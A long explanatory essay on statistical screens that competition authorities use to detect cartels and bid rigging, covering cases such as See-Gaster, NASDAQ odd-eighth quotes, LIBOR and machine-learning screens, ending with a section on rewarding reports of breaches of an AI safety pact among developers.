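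A normal bidding pattern after an investigation does not prove that the firms have stopped colluding. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed firms whose bids passed a test for bid rigging after an intervention, and found evidence that they were still colluding and had changed their bids to hide it. An authority that publishes its test may therefore find the next cartel harder to detect.

### Near-winners and near-losers

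A cartel may also leave no gap. Its members may still take turns winning or let each firm keep its existing customers, but honest firms can produce both patterns. A firm that has recently won several contracts may be too busy to bid low, so other firms win the next ones. A firm that served a customer last year may know the work better and be able to do it for less.

In *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (2022), Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at auctions that were almost tied. A competing firm cannot know exactly what its rival will bid, so when their bids are almost equal, either is about as likely to be the lower one. Each firm should therefore win about half of these auctions, even if one has lower costs, because that firm's bid should already reflect the advantage.

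The test compares the firms that narrowly lost with those that narrowly won:

β = average among near-losers − average among near-winners

The average can be of any feature known before the auction, such as how much work a firm has recently won or whether it held the previous contract. Under competition, β should approach zero as the bids get closer. If a cartel reserves contracts for the previous supplier, firms that narrowly win will be previous suppliers more often than firms that narrowly lose, and β will be negative.

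Kawai and colleagues first tried this on the Ohio milk auctions, where cartel members had testified that they left each school district to its existing supplier. The existing supplier's overall success rate was not very informative. It won 86 per cent of the time when only accused dairies bid (excluding two years in which the cartel broke down) and 81 per cent when none did. In near ties, however, the winner was 38 percentage points more likely than the loser to be the existing supplier when only accused dairies bid. When none did, the difference was 7 points, which could easily have been chance.

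They then examined about 11,000 auctions held by 16 Japanese municipalities, chosen because winning bids there were not isolated. Bidders who narrowly won had won less work in the previous 90 days than those who narrowly lost, by 0.14 standard deviations. In the small share of auctions where a bidder had held the previous contract, narrow winners were also 18 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be that bidder. Nobody had prosecuted these firms for collusion in the auctions studied.

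If collusion caused these differences, they should be larger where prices were high. This was true of the difference in recent work, which was 0.24 standard deviations among bids above each municipality's median winning bid and close to zero among those below it. But the advantage of previous suppliers was smaller among the high bids (26 points) than among the low ones (32 points), although the second figure comes from fewer than 500 bids. The evidence for illegal rotation is therefore stronger than the evidence that firms reserved contracts for previous suppliers.

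The comparison can also use a second round of bidding. In the Japanese ministry's auctions, the reserve price is secret, and if every bid exceeds it, the ministry announces the lowest bid and asks for new ones. Chassang and Kawai (2025) report in *Collusion in Public Procurement* that the firm with the lowest first bid was lowest again more than 95 per cent of the time, even when the first round had been almost tied, while the second and third firms changed places about half the time. Honest firms that were nearly equal in the first round should also have changed places often at the top, especially since the runner-up knew from the ministry's announcement how little it needed to cut its bid to beat the leader's first offer.

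Comparing near-winners with near-losers allows for a firm's costs to depend on the contracts it has already won. It therefore rules out explanations that the missing-bids test leaves open, such as competition in which busy firms bid higher or experienced firms bid lower. It cannot rule out competition in a market where firms know each other's costs exactly and can bid for free, because the firm with lower costs could bid just below its rival's cost and narrowly win every time. Kawai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that preparing a bid costs something, so a firm certain to lose would not bid.

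Both Japanese methods test for competition rather than for an agreement, so firms that collude only tacitly could also fail them. Chassang and Kawai point out that even when suspicious bids do not justify legal action, the buyer can change its auction rules. For example, it could stop publishing the losing bids to make it harder for cartel members to check on one another.

### When honest firms also bid

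Many cartels do not include every bidder, and honest bids can hide the pattern that cover bids create. Suppose the cartel in the earlier example bids 100, 106, 107 and 108, and two honest firms bid 102 and 115. The winner's lead falls from 6 to 2, and the losing bids are much further apart. The relative distance drops from 6.0 to 0.4, and the coefficient of variation rises from 3.4 to 4.9 per cent. These changes make the tender look competitive, even though the cartel still won at the price it chose.

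Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, measured this problem by adding simulated honest bids to the rigged Ticino tenders. When they added three to each tender, an older method that applied fixed thresholds to the two screens recognised only 15 per cent of the tenders as rigged.

They solved this by calculating the screens for every possible group of three or four bids within a tender, so the authority does not need to know beforehand which firms belong to the cartel. The six bids above contain 20 groups of three and 15 groups of four. One of the groups of four consists of the cartel's bids, and it still has a relative distance of 6.0 and a coefficient of variation of 3.4 per cent.

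An honest tender can also contain a group of bids that looks suspicious by chance. The honest bids of 100, 104, 109 and 115 have a relative distance of 0.73, but without the second bid it rises to 2.1. A tender with 13 bids, the largest number in the Ticino data, has 1,001 groups of three or four, so some are almost certain to look odd. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculated the mean, median, highest and lowest value of each screen across all the groups in a tender, rather than flagging it because of a single group. They then trained a computer program on tenders already known to be rigged or honest to recognise which combinations of these values were typical of a cartel.

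With five simulated honest bids in each rigged tender, this program made 43 per cent fewer errors than one that used only screens for the whole tender. The improvement was smaller in two real Swiss cases. One of them, the See-Gaster investigation, had begun with a screening method by Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017), *Screening for Bid-rigging*. The simulated firms did not react to the cartel, but real ones may raise their bids when they notice that others are charging more. When cartel members agree to compete for some tenders, as they did in See-Gaster, those tenders contain no cover bids for a screen to detect.

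## What can uniform or unusually steady prices reveal?

Sellers offer most goods at a posted price rather than by tender, so an authority often has no losing bids to study. It can still compare prices between sellers and follow them over time.

### Why a cartel's prices may barely move

A competing firm changes its price whenever that is profitable, so its price tends to follow its costs. Harrington and Imhof explain that cartel members may change prices only after consulting one another, and only when a change will not endanger the cartel. In a cartel that sold urethane, a chemical product, prices stayed very stable while the cost of the main input fluctuated widely.

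*A Variance Screen for Collusion* (Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues, 2005) cites two further theories of why a cartel's prices might be steady. Members know their own costs better than their partners do, so if each could cut its price when its costs fell, a member could cheat by pretending that its costs had fallen. A rigid price removes that excuse. A cartel may also pass on only part of each cost change, to avoid making customers suspicious.

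The simplest agreement is for every firm to charge the same price, but competition can also produce a uniform price, as it does among wheat farmers. In the 1970s the US Department of Justice set up a unit to investigate government auctions in which firms had submitted identical bids. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, the unit uncovered no conspiracies in six years.

A uniform price is more suspicious when the sellers differ. A petrol station on a main road with no rival nearby would normally charge more than one with competitors on either side. *Misallocation in Differentiated Product Markets* (Chaves, Clark and colleagues, 2025) studies Quebec City, where petrol stations began colluding on one common price.

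### Frozen perch for the US military

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues based their screen on a cartel that had already collapsed. Its members had rigged bids for frozen seafood sold to a military supply centre in Philadelphia, and prosecutors had collected price data for sentencing. Frozen perch was especially useful because the price of fresh perch was a good measure of its cost.

The researchers compared weekly prices from January 1987 to July 1988, when the cartel was operating, with those from September 1988 to September 1989. They left out the weeks in between, when prices were falling after reports of an investigation. The coefficient of variation here measures how much one price varies over time, rather than how much the bids in one tender differ.

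| | During the cartel | After its collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per pound | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.08 | $0.28 | +263% |
| Coefficient of variation of price | 2.2% | 9.5% | +332% |
| Average cost per pound | $0.72 | $0.77 | +7% |
| Coefficient of variation of cost | 15.8% | 22.4% | +42% |

After the cartel collapsed, the price the military paid fell by only a sixth but became more than four times as variable. Costs also varied more, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. During the cartel, the military's price had hardly moved, even though the price of fresh perch varied a good deal.

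The variance screen needs no cost data, which authorities seldom have. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues also thought it would be hard to evade, because a cartel that wanted its prices to vary normally would have to keep renegotiating them. But members could instead agree on a formula that ties prices to costs. Suppose competing bakers charge 50 more than their flour costs, and flour varies between 40 and 60. Their prices vary between 90 and 110, or 10 per cent either side of the average. If they secretly agree to add 70 instead, prices vary between 110 and 130, which is still about 8 per cent either side, so the screen would probably miss the cartel.

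### Petrol stations in Louisville

The same researchers then looked for a cartel that nobody had reported. They used regular petrol prices at 279 stations around Louisville, Kentucky, from February 1996 to August 2002. The prices came from fleet cards, which companies give to employees who drive for work. A station had no recorded price on days when nobody used a fleet card there, and some stations had fewer than one price a week. The researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, so part of the variation they measured at those stations was estimated.

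They expected any cartel to consist of neighbouring stations, because one covering the whole city would be very hard to organise and police. They mapped the stations and looked for clusters with high average prices and little variation, but found none. The highest coefficient of variation at any station was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas in the perch case it had more than quadrupled. The stations with the highest prices were mostly on major roads without a close competitor. Some stations along one road had slightly higher and steadier prices than others nearby, but the differences were small, and oil companies that run their own stations may simply change prices less often than independent owners.

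Louisville's stations may have been competing, or the screen may have missed a cartel. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues acknowledged both possibilities and remained unsure whether screening was "a good use of scarce enforcement resources". Their method also compared stations only with others in the same area, so if all the stations had colluded, as in Quebec City, none would have stood out.

Petrol cartels may not behave like the perch cartel. In *Collusion and Price Transmission*, a student paper on Germany, Hagman (2024) identified pairs of petrol brands that seemed to be colluding. Their stations responded to rises and falls in crude oil prices the same way other stations did.

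### The missing eighths on NASDAQ

The best-known price screen began as academic research on the NASDAQ stock market. At the time, share prices there were usually in eighths of a dollar. Dealers called market makers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it. The inside spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price among all dealers, and investors pay it when they trade at those prices.

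*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) compared 100 actively traded NASDAQ stocks with 100 of similar price and size on other American exchanges. For 70 of the NASDAQ stocks, including Apple Computer, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If every quote is a multiple of a quarter, the inside spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling quotes, cannot be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other usual influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and raised the possibility that the dealers were implicitly colluding.

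Other economists offered innocent explanations. In *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, Godek (1996) pointed to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer quotes the best price. A dealer then has less to gain from improving its quote. In *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, Kandel and Marx (1997) showed that when prices can move only in fixed steps, competing dealers may not reduce spreads to cost. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of academics, doubted that so many dealers could keep colluding. More than 500 firms could start trading any NASDAQ stock at two days' notice.

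The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, reviewed evidence that the academics lacked: thousands of hours of taped telephone calls and more than 18 million quote changes. The *Appendix* to its 1996 report describes a convention that senior traders taught to new ones. If dealers' own spreads in a stock were 75 cents or more, they quoted it only in quarters of a dollar. Before May 1994, more than 80 per cent of the main domestic NASDAQ stocks fitted this rule.

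On Instinet, a private trading system that ordinary investors could not use or see, dealers placed orders at odd eighths about as often as at even ones, in the same stocks that they quoted in quarters on NASDAQ. Neither the stocks themselves nor a preference for round numbers easily explains this difference.

Dealers had also blamed wide spreads on an automatic system for small orders, which could force them to trade up to 5,000 shares before they could change a quote. In January 1994 a new rule reduced that figure to 1,000, but spreads did not narrow overall.

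The tapes showed how dealers enforced the convention. Dealers who narrowed a spread received complaints and abusive calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later argued that quoting anonymously would let dealers escape such retaliation. Their results fitted the prediction that dealers who could quote anonymously would use odd prices more.

### Publicity and lawsuits

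Newspapers reported Christie and Schultz's findings on 26 May 1994. The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths far more often, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple followed one trading day later.

The timing suggests that exposure ended the collusion, but dealers were also under pressure from industry officials. At a meeting on 24 May, officials had urged about a hundred traders to narrow spreads or face regulation. They showed slides of stocks with wide spreads, including several of the first to change. Other stocks changed more slowly, and about 68 per cent still followed the convention in July 1995.

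The Justice Department opened its investigation shortly after the study appeared (Justice Department 1996). In July 1996 it brought a civil suit against 24 firms and settled it the same day. The firms admitted nothing but agreed to abandon the convention and record a sample of their traders' calls. They paid no penalty because the law did not allow the department to seek one. Under the settlement, published by the Justice Department as *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), parallel conduct alone could not prove a future violation of its terms.

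Investors recovered much more. CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd* reported that a judge had approved a $1.03 billion settlement with 37 brokerages, which denied wrongdoing. The missing prices revealed a convention that dealers enforced against one another, but neither the Justice Department nor the SEC found that all the dealers had ever met and expressly agreed on it, as members of a typical cartel do in secret.

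Economists still disagreed about how much the convention had cost investors. In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, Barclay (1997) followed 472 stocks that moved to other exchanges. Spreads fell sharply for stocks that dealers had quoted only in quarters, but not for the rest. In an unpublished draft, *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, Benston (2007) accepted that some dealers had tried to fix prices but doubted that they had succeeded. Benston attributed Barclay's result to 21 thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more, and to stocks whose spreads were already too narrow to fall.

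Barclay was a consultant to the investors who sued, and Benston had earlier reviewed the original research for the dealers' association. Benston was right that a spread of one eighth could not shrink. But stocks with very narrow spreads made up about two-thirds of those that dealers quoted in all eighths, and dealers presumably competed hardest in them. Leaving them out removes much of the competitive group needed for comparison. The evidence that dealers followed and enforced the convention is therefore much stronger than any estimate of its cost.

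### LIBOR before and after the scandal

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark for interest rates on loans and financial contracts around the world. It was based on the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. For the US dollar, sixteen banks submitted sealed quotes each day.

Journalists raised suspicions first. In April and May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* alleged that several banks were quoting rates that were too low. It compared their quotes with the cost of insuring against their default, and suggested that the banks wanted to avoid looking short of cash. The newspaper said its analysis did not prove manipulation.

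That August, economists circulated the first version of *Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012), which compared LIBOR with other short-term interest rates and the banks' quotes with one another. They found several unexpected patterns between January 2007 and May 2008. In March 2012, with investigations under way but before the first fine, *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012) described two main anomalies. LIBOR had been almost constant for nearly a year, and the banks' supposedly independent quotes had been virtually identical. Abrantes-Metz and Metz warned that the identical quotes might reflect explicit collusion, tacit collusion or no cooperation at all.

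In June 2012 authorities fined Barclays $450 million for trying to manipulate LIBOR over at least four years up to 2009. McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal* describes messages in which traders asked the bank's staff to submit particular rates, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In one exchange, a trader wanted a rate as high as possible, was offered 5.37 per cent and settled for 5.36.

The screens had therefore pointed to a benchmark that deserved investigation, but the misconduct at Barclays was not quite what they had flagged. The newspaper suspected banks of understating their rates, and the economists had noticed rates that were too steady and too similar. Requests to move a quote up one day and down another would not obviously produce either pattern, and a change of a hundredth of a percentage point would be almost impossible to find in the published figures. Only internal messages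 showed what the traders had done. The steady rate may also have had an innocent cause, since the US central bank left its main interest rate unchanged from June 2006 to September 2007.

### Compared with what?

Any price screen needs a benchmark for how prices would behave under competition. An earlier period in the same market is convenient, but the firms may already have been colluding then, or fighting a price war. The price of citric acid fell steeply before its producers formed their cartel and rose afterwards, so comparing the cartel's price with the lowest point would exaggerate the harm. The period after a cartel has similar problems, as the dispute between Connor and White over lysine showed, and it can't be used to find a cartel that is still running.

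Another region can serve as the benchmark if its costs are similar. In the 1980s organised crime ran a cartel that rigged large concrete contracts in New York. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report that concrete cost 70 per cent more there than in other US cities. New York is expensive, but few goods there cost that much more. Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The FTC has compared petrol prices in selected cities with prices in cities where collusion is unlikely because there are many sellers. By 2005 the unusual prices it had found were mostly short-lived or had an obvious cause, such as a broken pipeline.

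A market known to be competitive may differ from the suspected one in other ways. Other stock exchanges were an imperfect benchmark for NASDAQ because they did not rely on competing dealers in the same way and their customers paid commissions separately. Instinet was a better benchmark because the same dealers traded the same stocks there at the same time, in trades of similar size.

Even with a good benchmark, a sudden change in how much prices vary can have nothing to do with a cartel. Suppose flour stays between 49 and 51 for two years and then, after a drought, starts to vary between 40 and 60. The honest bakers' prices, which used to vary between 99 and 101, now vary between 90 and 110. Anyone screening only bread prices would suspect that a cartel had just collapsed and, if flour prices later settled down, that a new one had formed. The perch study avoided this mistake by checking costs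 as well.

A lasting change in how a market works can be just as misleading. If an oil company takes over several independent petrol stations and sets their prices centrally, prices may become steadier and more alike without any agreement between competitors. Mexico's largest public health provider paid high, stable prices for insulin and calcium in successive tenders, until prices suddenly fell sharply and varied more. Harrington and Imhof attribute this to the end of a cartel and think the price chart alone would have justified an investigation. But a new supplier or different tender rules could have produced a similar chart.

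Repeated switching between two price levels is harder to explain innocently. Harrington and Imhof report that in 123 of 139 tenders for road paving, the winning bid was between 91 and 95 per cent of the maximum allowed. In the other 16, it was exactly the minimum allowed, which was always below 85 per cent of the maximum. A rise in the cost of asphalt might move bids from one level to the other, but it would not keep moving them back and forth with nothing in between. The likely explanation is a cartel whose members bid as low as the rules allowed when they failed to agree or faced an outsider.

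## What have competition authorities found with screens?

Most tests of screens use cartels that have already been exposed. In 2008 the Swiss Competition Commission began a project to find cartels by itself, because its cases depended heavily on confessions and tips. In 2013 a statistical study led it to open an investigation into road builders whom no informant had reported.

### How the Swiss found the See-Gaster cartel

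Imhof and colleagues obtained the bid-opening records of 282 road-building tenders that the canton of St. Gallen held from 2004 to 2010. The records contained 1,491 bids by 138 firms, and the winning bids totaled CHF 216 million.

They began with the two screens described earlier, the coefficient of variation and the relative distance. Neither changed noticeably over the seven years. A cartel like Ticino's, which included every firm and then collapsed, would have produced a visible break. But the averages could still have hidden a few firms that rigged only some of the tenders.

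The researchers therefore looked for tenders that were suspicious on both screens, with a coefficient of variation of at most 6 per cent and a relative distance above 1. The 6 per cent limit came from a loosely organised cartel in the canton of Aargau. These limits picked out 80 tenders, and stricter limits of 3 per cent and 1.3 picked out 38. Under either rule, the same 17 firms had bid in at least a tenth of the suspicious tenders.

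The next step was to count how often these firms had bid in the same tenders, out of the 80. Some rarely had, but one firm had bid in 17 tenders and another had bid in 16 of those. Repeating the count on smaller groups identified six firms that regularly bid in the same tenders, and a second group that did so less often. The six were most active in one region, where they had won 19 of the 21 suspicious tenders. Only six firms based there had road building as their main business, and a range of hills made it expensive for others to compete.

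Finally, the researchers compared the six firms' bids in pairs, as in Imhof's study of Ticino. Two firms hardly ever both bid low in the same tender, and each firm won about as often against another as it lost, as if they were counting wins to keep them even. The rarity of two low bids is weak evidence of collusion, because the researchers had selected tenders in which the winner was well ahead, and two low bids were unlikely in those tenders anyway. The selection does not explain the even split of wins, but honest firms of similar size might also win about equally often.

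A small number of bidders might also have made the bids look odd without any collusion. In about 80 per cent of the suspicious tenders, the canton had invited a few firms to bid instead of letting anyone compete. Imhof and colleagues replied that the link between the number of bids and the screens disappeared when they removed the 80 tenders. But they had chosen those tenders for their extreme values, so removing them would have weakened the link anyway. Their regional comparison is more convincing, because contracts in the suspicious region did not differ significantly from those elsewhere in size or number of bidders.

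### The searches and the ruling

The authority opened its investigation on 15 April 2013 and began searching firms the next day, according to a ruling by Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, *B-6808/2016*, 2025). A parallel ruling, *B-6844/2016* (2025), names the five firms. At the start of each search, officials explained that the firm could still apply for leniency. Implenia, a construction company that was not among the five, confessed first and paid no fine. Walo, one of the five, confessed second and had its fine cut by 45 per cent.

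The investigation found that eight firms had met every two to four weeks. Before each meeting, one of them sent round a list of coming projects, and each firm put one or two stars beside those it wanted. The firm that wanted a project most then arranged separately for the others to protect it, unless they had agreed to compete. One member, Hagedorn, also kept lists of who had received protection and marked the projects on which an outsider would bid.

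A second list covered small private jobs, such as paving the ground in front of a garage. The first firm to quote for a job entered it on the list, so the others knew to quote a higher price. A screen of public tenders could not have found this part of the scheme, because private customers do not publish the quotes they receive.

In July 2016 the authority ruled against all eight firms and imposed fines totalling more than CHF 5 million. Switzerland's contribution to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that every firm the screen had identified was guilty. The screen had missed two members, one that never bid in the tenders examined and one that bid too rarely.

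This perfect record applies only to the firms left at the end of the process. Most of the 17 firms on the first list never became part of the case. Of the 80 suspicious tenders, 59 were in other regions, and the case did not settle whether those had been rigged.

The cartel had also ended before the screen found it. Its members stopped in mid-2009, after the authority searched road builders in Aargau, so the screen led to punishment but did not lower prices. However, it did prompt Implenia and Walo to confess once the authority was investigating them. Neither had come forward in the nearly four years since the cartel ended.

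In November 2025 the court upheld the finding against Hagedorn but cut the firm's fine from CHF 2.3–2.5 million to CHF 1.3–1.5 million, partly because the appeal had taken nine years. The court also criticised some of the authority's statistics, though not the original screen. The authority had calculated that the cartel succeeded in 77 per cent of 193 projects and called this simple arithmetic, but the firms' economists got 71.5 per cent. The court said the economists would have had no trouble reproducing the authority's figure if the calculation were that simple. It treated the poor explanation as a minor breach of Hagedorn's rights, which the authority had put right during the appeal. The case has since gone to the Federal Supreme Court.

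### How often trained programs are wrong

People had chosen the limits for the See-Gaster screen from earlier cases. In *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, Huber and Imhof (2018) used algorithms to work out how to combine the screens, using data from 483 Swiss tenders. Four cartels had rigged 300 of these tenders, and the other 183 came from the years after those cartels ended.

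Huber and Imhof trained the programs on a random three-quarters of the tenders and used them to estimate the probability that each remaining tender was rigged. They repeated this 100 times. One program used lasso, a type of regression that drops predictors of little value, and the other combined several methods.

| Program | Flags a tender if the probability is at least | Rigged tenders missed | Honest tenders flagged |
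|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 50% | 9% | 31% |
| Combined | 50% | 12% | 24% |
| Lasso | 70% | 23% | 15% |
| Combined | 70% | 20% | 14% |

With the 50 per cent threshold, both programs classified slightly more than 80 per cent of all tenders correctly, but they were much better at recognising rigged tenders than honest ones. Huber and Imhof recommended the 70 per cent threshold, because an authority may consider a needless investigation worse than missing a rigged tender. With a 90 per cent threshold, however, lasso detected only 38 per cent of rigged tenders.

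These tests were easier than a real search because every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel. The random division also meant that the programs had usually been trained on other tenders by the same cartel they were tested on. An authority looking for an unknown cartel has no such examples.

Partial cartels are harder to detect. Researchers tried several programs on tenders from See-Gaster and from a road-building cartel in the canton of Graubünden. The programs classified 81 to 83 per cent of tenders correctly when every bidder in the rigged tenders belonged to the cartel, and 61 to 84 per cent when outsiders also bid. Screening small groups of bids within each tender, as described earlier, raised accuracy by a few percentage points when outsiders bid.

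The two fixed limits that had exposed See-Gaster did much worse on the same data. They flagged only a third of the tenders rigged by complete cartels, and 9 to 15 per cent of the rigged tenders in which outsiders also bid. The original screen may therefore have missed most of the tenders that the See-Gaster firms rigged. It still found the firms because it needed only enough suspicious tenders with the same few bidders.

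A program trained in one country may fail in another. In *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2022), Huber, Imhof and Ishii correctly classified 88 to 97 per cent of tenders from Okinawa, Japan, using programs trained on Okinawan tenders. Accuracy fell substantially when they trained a program on Swiss tenders and tested it on Japanese ones, or the reverse, because some honest Japanese bids resembled rigged Swiss ones.

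Imhof, Viklund and Huber had more success in *Catching Bid-Rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (2025), which covered 13 markets in seven countries. Their program classified 80 to 90 per cent of tenders correctly in markets left out of its training data. But an authority cannot tell from an overall rate how many honest firms it would suspect.

### Why most flags can be false

The number of false alarms depends on the base rate, which here is the share of tenders that firms have rigged. In Huber and Imhof's data, this share was 62 per cent, far higher than an authority should expect in ordinary procurement records.

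Suppose firms have rigged 5 per cent of 10,000 tenders. A screen catches 80 per cent of the rigged tenders and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the honest ones, much as the combined program did at the higher threshold. It flags 400 of the 500 rigged tenders, but also 1,425 of the 9,500 honest ones, so only 22 per cent of the tenders it flags are rigged. The table shows how this figure changes with the proportion of tenders that are rigged.

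| Share of tenders rigged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,425 | 22% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% |
| 62% | 4,960 | 570 | 90% |

A flag is still useful when only 5 per cent of tenders are rigged, because a flagged tender is more than four times as likely to be rigged as one picked at random. An authority can also wait for several flags before it acts. Suppose it examines a group of firms that have bid together 20 times. Honest firms would average three flags, and a cartel that rigged every tender would average 16. If each flag were independent of the others, an honest group would get ten or more in only about one case in 4,000, while a cartel would almost always do so. The Swiss authority used similar reasoning to narrow its search from 80 tenders to six firms.

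False flags are not independent, however. If honest firms share an asphalt supplier, for example, the screen may flag them repeatedly. An authority that compares many groups will also find some that look suspicious by chance, and even the 138 firms in the St. Gallen data form 9,453 pairs. Repeated flags are a good reason to look more closely at a group, but officials still have to check for lasting innocent causes.

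### Screening in other countries

Since 2006, Korea's Fair Trade Commission has run an automatic system that scores public tenders on features such as the number of bidders and the winning price. Brazil's authorities screened regional petrol prices and later started a project called Cérebro ("brain") to search tender data. Spain's authority has an economic intelligence unit that does similar work. In 2019, the US Justice Department set up the Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which combines data analysis with training for officials who buy goods and services.

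The existence of these programmes does not show how many cartels their screens have found. The strike force's investigations, for example, can also begin with a tip from an official it has trained. A strict count should include only cases in which the statistics came before any tip or confession. See-Gaster clearly qualifies. Mexico's medicines case may also qualify, since Imhof and colleagues report that the country's authority used price screens to identify the bid rigging. Other cases are less certain.

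Even the Swiss authority does not screen all tenders routinely. Many procurement offices still send their bid records on paper, and the three to five economists who work on screening also have cartels to prosecute. According to Switzerland's OECD note, the authority mainly collects data when it already has doubts about a market, for instance after a buyer has complained. Screening can then turn a weak complaint into an investigation, but it does not raise the initial suspicion.

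In 2017 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority released a free program that public bodies could use to screen their own tenders for cartels, but later withdrew it. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, had strongly criticised the program in *"Screening for Cartels" in Public Procurement* (2019). Each buyer ran it separately, so it could not use other buyers' data, and publishing the tests showed cartels what to avoid. Sanchez-Graells warned that buyers who relied on a faulty tool might wrongly believe that firms were competing for their contracts.

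Defenders of screening reply that authorities use screens only to decide where to look. If so, a false positive wastes some of an economist's time, and a missed cartel is no harder to find than before. This is a good answer if the authority keeps using its other methods and does not assume that unflagged tenders are free of collusion.

This answer is weaker for a buyer that wants reassurance. In the example with a 5 per cent base rate, an unflagged tender has only a 1.2 per cent chance of being rigged, so some reassurance is justified. But if outsiders' bids reduced the share of rigged tenders the screen catches from 80 to 15 per cent, the screen would flag rigged and honest tenders at the same rate. An unflagged tender would then have a 5 per cent chance of being rigged, the same as before screening.

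By early 2025 the British authority was trying a new tool that it ran itself on large sets of bids. This should avoid some of the old program's problems, because an authority can combine data from many buyers and does not have to publish its tests.

### Why a flag is not proof

Imhof and colleagues wanted their screen to produce evidence reliable enough to justify opening an investigation. They did not expect it to prove an agreement, since bids alone seldom can.

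The See-Gaster firms' economists argued that any agreement had probably ended by March 2008, over a year earlier than the authority believed, and that something else must have caused the changes in bidding. The authority had about 90 project lists, Hagedorn's records and the accounts of two firms that had confessed. With only the bids, it could have answered only with more statistics. To illustrate how the system worked, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht compared the handwritten notes on one list, from a meeting on 16 April 2009, with what the firms then did on individual projects.

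Statistics were still useful at this stage because they helped the authority show how often the cartel had succeeded. But they also gave the defence something to challenge, and the authority had to explain them again on appeal. An authority that relies on a complicated program may find this even harder, because it has to explain to judges and defendants why the program flagged a particular firm.

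### Could cartels disguise their bids?

The Swiss authority decided to tell the public how its screen works. It reasoned that firms would fear detection more, researchers could improve the method, and buyers could start screening too, as some cantons have done. The authority accepted that a clever cartel might change its bids in response.

A cartel could easily avoid the two original limits. In the earlier example, its members bid 100, 106, 107 and 108, giving a coefficient of variation of 3.4 per cent and a relative distance of 6.0. If the losers bid 104, 112 and 118 instead, the coefficient of variation rises to 7.4 per cent and the relative distance falls to 0.6, so neither screen flags the bids. The chosen firm still wins at 100, by a safe 4 per cent. The main drawback is that one firm now looks expensive, at 18 per cent above the winning bid.

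Members could also stay out of some tenders. Calculating the relative distance takes at least three bids, and Huber and Imhof's programs used only tenders with four or more. Neither method would cover a tender with two bids, although the buyer might wonder why so few firms bid.

Cartels find it harder to disguise their bids when an authority studies many tenders together. To pass the test for missing bids, for example, losing firms would sometimes have to bid just above the intended winner. A buyer that also considers quality might then choose one of them instead. The cartel would still receive its high price, but it would have to compensate the intended winner, perhaps with an extra turn. The members also need some way to share contracts, so the same firms may keep bidding in the same tenders and taking turns winning, even if each tender looks normal.

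The Swiss authority argues that a cartel which plans its bids this carefully needs more coordination and may leave more evidence. Witnesses and leniency applicants can still expose the cartel, and the authority can then use the disguised bids to train better programs. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of a burden the extra coordination is. Kawai and Nakabayashi's evidence from Japan, described earlier, suggests that some colluding firms found it acceptable. See-Gaster provides no evidence either way, because the cartel had ended before its members could have known about the screen.

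## Could rewards for reporting expose a breach of an AI safety pact?

An AI safety pact is an agreement among AI developers, or among states, to limit or delay risky AI development. For example, several developers might promise not to train models above a certain size until they have better safeguards. One of them would breach the pact by secretly training a larger model.

Leniency works against cartels because every member is guilty and holds evidence against the others. A breach of an AI safety pact is usually one developer's secret. It resembles cheating on a cartel more than the cartel itself, because one party breaks the agreement and the others suffer. Rivals that have kept the pact would gladly report the breach, but they have little evidence. They can only guess from the results, much as Stigler's cartel members had to infer secret discounts from lost customers. The evidence is with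 the employees who trained the model, the contractors who helped them and the companies that supplied the computers.

Reporting would also serve a different purpose in a safety pact, which is to preserve the agreement. Leniency breaks up cartels by making their members distrust each other, but a safety pact needs trust, because a developer that suspects its rivals of a breach has a reason to break the pact too. Rewards for reporting would help if they convinced each developer that it would hear about a rival's breach.

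### Three ways to reward a report

An authority could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports its own breach. A developer that acted alone has no accomplice who might confess first, so it will confess only if it fears exposure by someone else, such as an employee who has complained. This kind of leniency is most useful when the directors did not plan the breach, for instance if they discover that a research team exceeded the limit without telling them.

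When several parties break the rules together, immunity for the first to report again creates a race to confess. Two developers might secretly share a forbidden training run, or a cloud company might knowingly rent out computers for such a run and disguise the bill. Each party then has evidence against the other, so both have a reason to report quickly, as in the two-firm game described earlier.

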